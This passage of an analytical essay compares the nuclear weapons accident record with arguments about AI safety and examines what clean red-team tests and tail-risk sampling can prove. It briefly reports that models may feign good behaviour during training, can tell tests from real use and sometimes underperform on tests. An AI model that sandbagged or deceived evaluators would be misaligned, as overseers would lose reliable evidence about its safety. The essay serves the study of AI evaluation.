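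Sornette and colleagues describe three ways to judge a system's performance. A raw outcome is the result itself, here zero detonations. A risk-adjusted outcome takes account of the risks along the way, as the precursor sum does. A prospective assessment is a judgment of how the system would cope with conditions it has not yet faced, which neither the zero nor the sum can provide. Scouras, writing about nuclear war, similarly calls the study of close calls a "necessary, but incomplete and uncertain" guide to the future.

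### Why near misses reassure people

A near miss contains both good and bad news, but experiments suggest that people mostly notice the good news. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss that chance had kept from becoming a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who failed.

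Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, participants made decisions for a simulated Mars rover whose wheels might be damaged. Everyone received the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt that the risk was lower but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so it is hard to explain their choice as a sensible response to new evidence.

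Past luck can also affect how much risk people take when the outcome is obviously random. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* reports experiments in which participants predicted coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. A bet on at least none paid 25 cents, a bet on at least one paid 50 cents, and the prize doubled at each step up to $8 for all five. With a fair coin, betting on at least three has the best average return, $1, however well the earlier predictions went. But participants who had been lucky made riskier bets. The effect was consistent across three experiments but fairly small, with regression coefficients from 0.10 to 0.17.

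How people hear about a near miss also affects how cautious they are. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied why people are so often unprepared for known hazards such as hurricanes. They distinguish "resilient" near misses, in which people learn that the danger was avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, in which they learn that disaster almost happened. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, resilient near misses make people take substantially fewer precautions, while vulnerable ones leave them about as cautious as people who have heard of no near miss.

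This corresponds closely to the two readings in Sandia's film. "The bomb worked exactly like designed" makes Goldsboro a resilient near miss, and "one switch prevented the nuclear detonation" makes it a vulnerable one. If the experiments are a good guide, officials who heard the reassuring version would have relaxed, and those who heard the alarming version would have done no more than before. (The experiments used students, NASA staff and small stakes, so they may not predict how a general would behave.)

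The fact that the switch stayed at "safe" at Goldsboro was only slightly reassuring. Someone who had thought a one in ten chance and a one in 10,000 chance of its being at "arm" equally plausible should afterwards have been about 53 per cent confident in the lower figure, up from 50. The safing pins, however, did come out. If an optimist had put the chance of a break-up pulling them out at one in 100, and a pessimist at one in two, that result would favour the pessimist by 50 to 1. With figures like these, the safeguards that failed provide far more evidence than the one that held, and the accident should make people more worried overall.

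Feynman criticized NASA officials for treating damage that earlier shuttle flights had survived as evidence of a safety margin. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on those flights, in one case to a third of a seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a new bridge carries its expected load but a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood the seal erosion well enough to know it would stop at a third on the next flight.

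The safing pins at Goldsboro, which the aircraft's break-up pulled out of both bombs, were like the shuttle's eroded seals. Calling the ready/safe switch a remaining margin of safety would repeat NASA's mistake. But the comparison is limited, because the shuttle kept flying with the same seals, while Sandia engineers investigated the Goldsboro bombs at once and, within weeks, recommended speeding up a change to the switches on similar bombs.

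Others were slower to treat such accidents as warnings. The Pentagon kept armed bombers in the air for another seven years (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). According to Schlosser's sources, as Burr reports them, Donald Cotter responded to the burned circuit boards by saying, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

Feynman found another case in the shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades had begun to crack. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked blade as a failure. NASA counted only a blade that had broken completely, and Feynman noted that no engine had ever failed by that definition. He allowed that this approach might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. Similarly, a record that counts only nuclear detonations as failures is reassuring only if the safeguards that failed could not, in a slightly different accident, have caused the last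 one to fail too.

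## What a clean record can support in arguments about AI

People discussing the risks of artificial intelligence online sometimes take comfort from nuclear weapons. Thousands of these weapons have existed for decades and nobody has used one in war since 1945, so perhaps people will cope with AI too. That comfort depends on the decisions of political leaders, which the accident record does not measure. But the accident record supports a better argument of the same kind, because it concerns engineers keeping a dangerous machine under control:

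1. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, despite dozens of serious accidents.
2. The weapons' safeguards explain this.
3. AI systems will have comparable safeguards.
4. An AI catastrophe is therefore unlikely.

Supporters could add that the weapons' designers achieved this clean record with primitive computers and despite some resistance from the military. AI developers also have a selfish reason to be careful, since a catastrophe would probably harm them too.

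Scholars mostly compare AI with nuclear weapons for purposes other than arguing from the clean record. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects such as international rivalry, treaties and safety regulation. Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even though the technologies differ greatly, because it supplies concepts, warnings about policies that failed and examples of ambitious proposals. None of those uses requires AI and nuclear weapons to have similar accident rates, though the argument from the clean record comes much closer to requiring it.

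### How well the premises hold up

No accident has produced a nuclear yield, but saying that dozens of accidents tested the safeguards overstates the evidence. At most 14 of the listed American accidents could have fired a weapon electrically, and at most three tested one-point safety.

Safeguards explain part of the record. An open switch stopped the parachute bomb at Goldsboro from detonating, and a refit probably made the Palomares bombs safer. We know this from wreckage and laboratory tests. The clean record alone couldn't show it, because there would probably have been no nuclear detonations even with much weaker safeguards. Anyone who wants to credit AI safeguards with a clean record needs similar evidence from examining incidents and testing the safeguards.

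The claim that AI will get comparable safeguards is the most doubtful. Nuclear weapons eventually had a numerical limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident would cause a detonation. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) find nothing like it in the European, American and Chinese rules on AI. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) also find no agreed limits for AI, and argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with weaker standards of their own. They say that democratic deliberation largely set the older American limits. That may be true of nuclear power, but military planners and a Pentagon official drew up the limits for nuclear weapons.

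A limit on paper would not be enough either. Walske issued the weapons standards 23 years after the first bomb, and 22 years later only half the stockpile had the new safety design. If AI safeguards took as long to arrive, several generations of systems would have come and gone without them. (Whether AI could have an equivalent of the weapons' safety hardware is a separate engineering question.)

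AI developers often plan to combine several imperfect safeguards, which works well only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. To check this, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as people intend) against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In one, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In another, an AI system does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged that five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. For example, a model might learn early in training to feign good behaviour, or checking an answer might be about as hard as producing it.

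This is another case of common-cause failure, but the analysis also gives some grounds for hope. Two other techniques have largely different weaknesses. In one, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and in the other, engineers directly adjust a model's internal activity. Together they would cover nearly all the conditions, if developers could make them work in the same system. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They judged whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how often it would, so a probability of failure can't be calculated from their table.

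Even if AI did get comparable safeguards, they would not necessarily make a catastrophe unlikely. A safeguard that fails once in a million accidents is excellent for a weapon that might have 14 serious accidents in its history. If an AI system relied on an equally good safeguard a million times a day, the safeguard would fail about once a day. The argument therefore also needs a premise about how often AI safeguards will be seriously tested and how bad each failure would be.

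### What carries over from the weapons record

The weapons record shows that a dangerous technology can go for decades without its worst accident. That is a good answer to the claim that such an accident must come soon. But it is a single example, and people cite it because it turned out well. Nuclear power stations had three severe accidents over much the same period.

The history also shows that engineers can find a fault by testing and repair it before an accident exposes it, as Los Alamos did with the weapon that later fell on Palomares. AI developers can hope to do the same, but the example supports looking hard for faults rather than waiting for an accident to reveal them.

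Neither the zero-event bound of 19 per cent nor the limit of one in a million is evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The bound comes from 14 accidents involving bombs and warheads in crashes, falls and fires, and no AI event counts as the same kind of trial.

The record is also not evidence that untested safeguards work, such as the switches in a bomb that had no core and so could not have produced a nuclear explosion. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that developers may never have tested an AI safeguard with the permissions and components the system has in actual use. A filter that works on a chatbot could fail when the same model can run programs and send money.

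Years when the hazard was different should not count as evidence either. Weapon accidents became less frequent after 1968, but this did not show that the weapons had become safer. Similarly, ten years without harm from weak AI systems would be poor evidence about the safety of strong ones.

Pessimists can make the same mistakes, for example by arguing that the world survived its nuclear accidents by luck and that with AI the luck will run out. Attributing survival to luck doesn't establish a failure rate either. If the Goldsboro switch had a one in ten chance of being at "arm", the world had a narrow escape in January 1961, but we can't infer from that how many narrow escapes AI will bring or how they will end. Nor can we estimate the number of hidden defects in AI models from the number in 1950s weapons, because those defects came from the behaviour of explosives, wires and switches.

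Pessimists about AI can draw one good lesson from the nuclear record, which is that officials were much more confident than the evidence justified, as in the 1958 briefing paper for Eisenhower. This is a reason to ask AI companies for the tests behind their assurances, but not to assume that the assurances are false.

### AI's own clean record

No AI system is known to have caused deaths on the scale of a nuclear explosion in a city. To infer much from that, we would need a count of the times an AI system could have done so, roughly stable conditions, and some confidence that people would notice failures.

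The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. But most of that use, such as asking for a recipe, could not cause a catastrophe however badly the model failed, just as a training bomb falling off a trailer could not cause a nuclear detonation.

For some dangers, the number of relevant exposures may be close to zero. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, although they were improving in relevant areas. If so, billions of earlier conversations ended without a loss of control because the systems were not capable of escaping it. Like crashes in which the nuclear capsule was in a box outside the bomb, those conversations hardly tested the safeguards.

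Conversations with an AI model are not independent trials either. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models underlie products in health care, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. For such a fault, a billion conversations with one model might count as little more than one trial, much as four bombs on the same aircraft might.

Even a large and careful record can mislead if nobody has defined what it counts. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses this problem, using automated driving as its example. Records from use provide little evidence when the number of chances to fail is undefined, or when the vehicles operated in different conditions from those the claim covers. A million miles on dry motorways, for instance, would be weak evidence about safety on city streets in snow.

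Conditions also change much faster for AI than they did for weapons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, so evidence from an AI model may be out of date within months. Evidence from accidents with the Mark 28 bomb stayed relevant for decades. One of these bombs survived the fire at Lakenheath in 1961, and Brodie was still worried about the same type in 1987.

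AI progress may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate properly, just as they could not check the thousandfold figure for Palomares.

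People would notice an AI catastrophe that killed thousands, but they could easily miss the smaller failures that might warn of one. An investigator at Goldsboro could dig up the bomb and see which switches had closed. A programmer may never discover that a model put a security flaw in software, and a patient may never learn that a chatbot's advice was wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models then made mistakes, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about the same on standard tests.

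### What a clean safety test shows

Instead of waiting for accidents, AI developers usually run red-team tests before releasing a model, in which people or programs try to get harmful answers from it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule of three to tests that find no harmful answers. If a model gives none in response to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test, the zero-event bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 per cent. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of eight test sets Kaur examined, the bound is 0.14 per cent.

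Kaur thinks such tests have some value. Suppose we want to know whether a model gives harmful answers one time in 100 or one time in 200. A clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Even a result with exactly one harmful answer would favour it by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate should give about five. But if the choice is between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, a clean result favours the lower rate by only 1.03 to 1, while one harmful answer would favour the higher rate by nearly 2 to 1. With 520 prompts, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result when the higher of the two rates is below about one in 750. One accidental nuclear detonation would likewise have been stronger evidence than the clean record.

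Larger tests help only up to a point. A tester who wants less than a 5 per cent chance of passing a harmful model needs 299 prompts if the model's harm rate is one in 100, and almost 300,000 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur puts the feasible maximum at 100,000 prompts, so developers need other evidence for very rare harms.

One alternative is a test that better separates acceptable models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team of skilled attackers can break 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, that result alone favours "acceptable" by nine to one. Kaur calculates that ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000. A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough, however. If the same team could also break 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure would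 favour "acceptable" by only 1.5 to 1.

To learn how often the team breaks unsafe models, developers need to have it test a model they know is unsafe. They often build such models, but Kaur found that they almost never report the result. Even this check could mislead them. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that models in experiments have sometimes underperformed during tests. The weapons laboratories never had this problem, because a weapon behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

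### From a clean test to a million requests a day

Suppose a company tests a model on 2,100 dangerous requests and gets no harmful answers. It then releases the model, and the public sends it a billion requests a day, of which one in 1,000, or a million a day, resembles the dangerous requests in the test. (The traffic figures are invented.) The table shows Kaur's calculations alongside the expected number of harmful answers.

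| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts all pass | Chance that 2,100 prompts all pass | Expected harmful answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 1 |

The bound of one in 701 allows up to about 1,430 harmful answers a day. The true number could also be one a day or none, and in either case the test would almost certainly have found no harmful answers. To lower the bound to one harmful answer a day, the company would need about three million clean results.

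This calculation assumes that the 2,100 prompts are independent. Test writers often reword one template into a family of prompts, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the prompts came in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction would make them equivalent to about 620 independent prompts. The bound would rise to roughly 4,800 harmful answers a day.

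Most harmful answers do not lead to a catastrophe, so the company also needs to know how often they cause serious harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one harmful answer in a million leads to a serious accident. The same clean test is compatible with 1,430 harmful answers a day, which would cause an accident about every two years, and with one a day, which would cause an accident about every 2,700 years.

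The example also assumes that real requests resemble the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts clustered together, apart from the real queries. Without some assumption that links test prompts to real ones, a clean test puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. The mismatch could make the test overstate the risk, since test writers choose hostile prompts and most users have harmless purposes. But Kaur's sample covered ordinary use, so it does not show how closely the tests resemble the requests of determined attackers.

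### Measuring rare failures

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one safe answer does not guarantee that the next will be safe. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave models the same prompts many times. Some models that scored similarly after a few answers per prompt failed at substantially different rates when prompted many more times. Broadwater counted both gibberish and harmful answers as failures, so those rates measure reliability more than danger.

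Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used much more repetition in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When set to always pick the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

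Because making 10,000 attempts per request takes a lot of computation, Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They adjust the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They collect answers from this version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer once in ten tries and the original would give it once in 100,000, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. It matched the results of brute-force sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples.

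The method somewhat resembles the hydronuclear experiments, in which Los Alamos tested altered versions of a weapon to work out how the real one would behave. Osborne and Sayer had found that a weapon's safety could depend on exactly where its explosive began to detonate, and Angell and colleagues found that a model's safety could similarly depend on exactly how a user phrased a request. For one hateful request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about one in a million, but it rose to 19 per cent with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

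The risk estimated for one wording of a request is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use. Angell and colleagues had more success when they estimated the risk for 30 per cent of their reworded requests and used the results to forecast the worst cases among the rest. That was a fairly easy test, because both groups came from the same original requests and the same rewording program. Real users would vary their requests in more ways, and the researchers did not test long conversations or models that reason step by step before answering. The method also needs access to a model's internal workings and relies on another AI model to classify answers as harmful or not.

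People outside AI companies have limited access to red-team results, and even published results can be hard to weigh because the basic counts are often missing. In a preliminary review of nine published safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.
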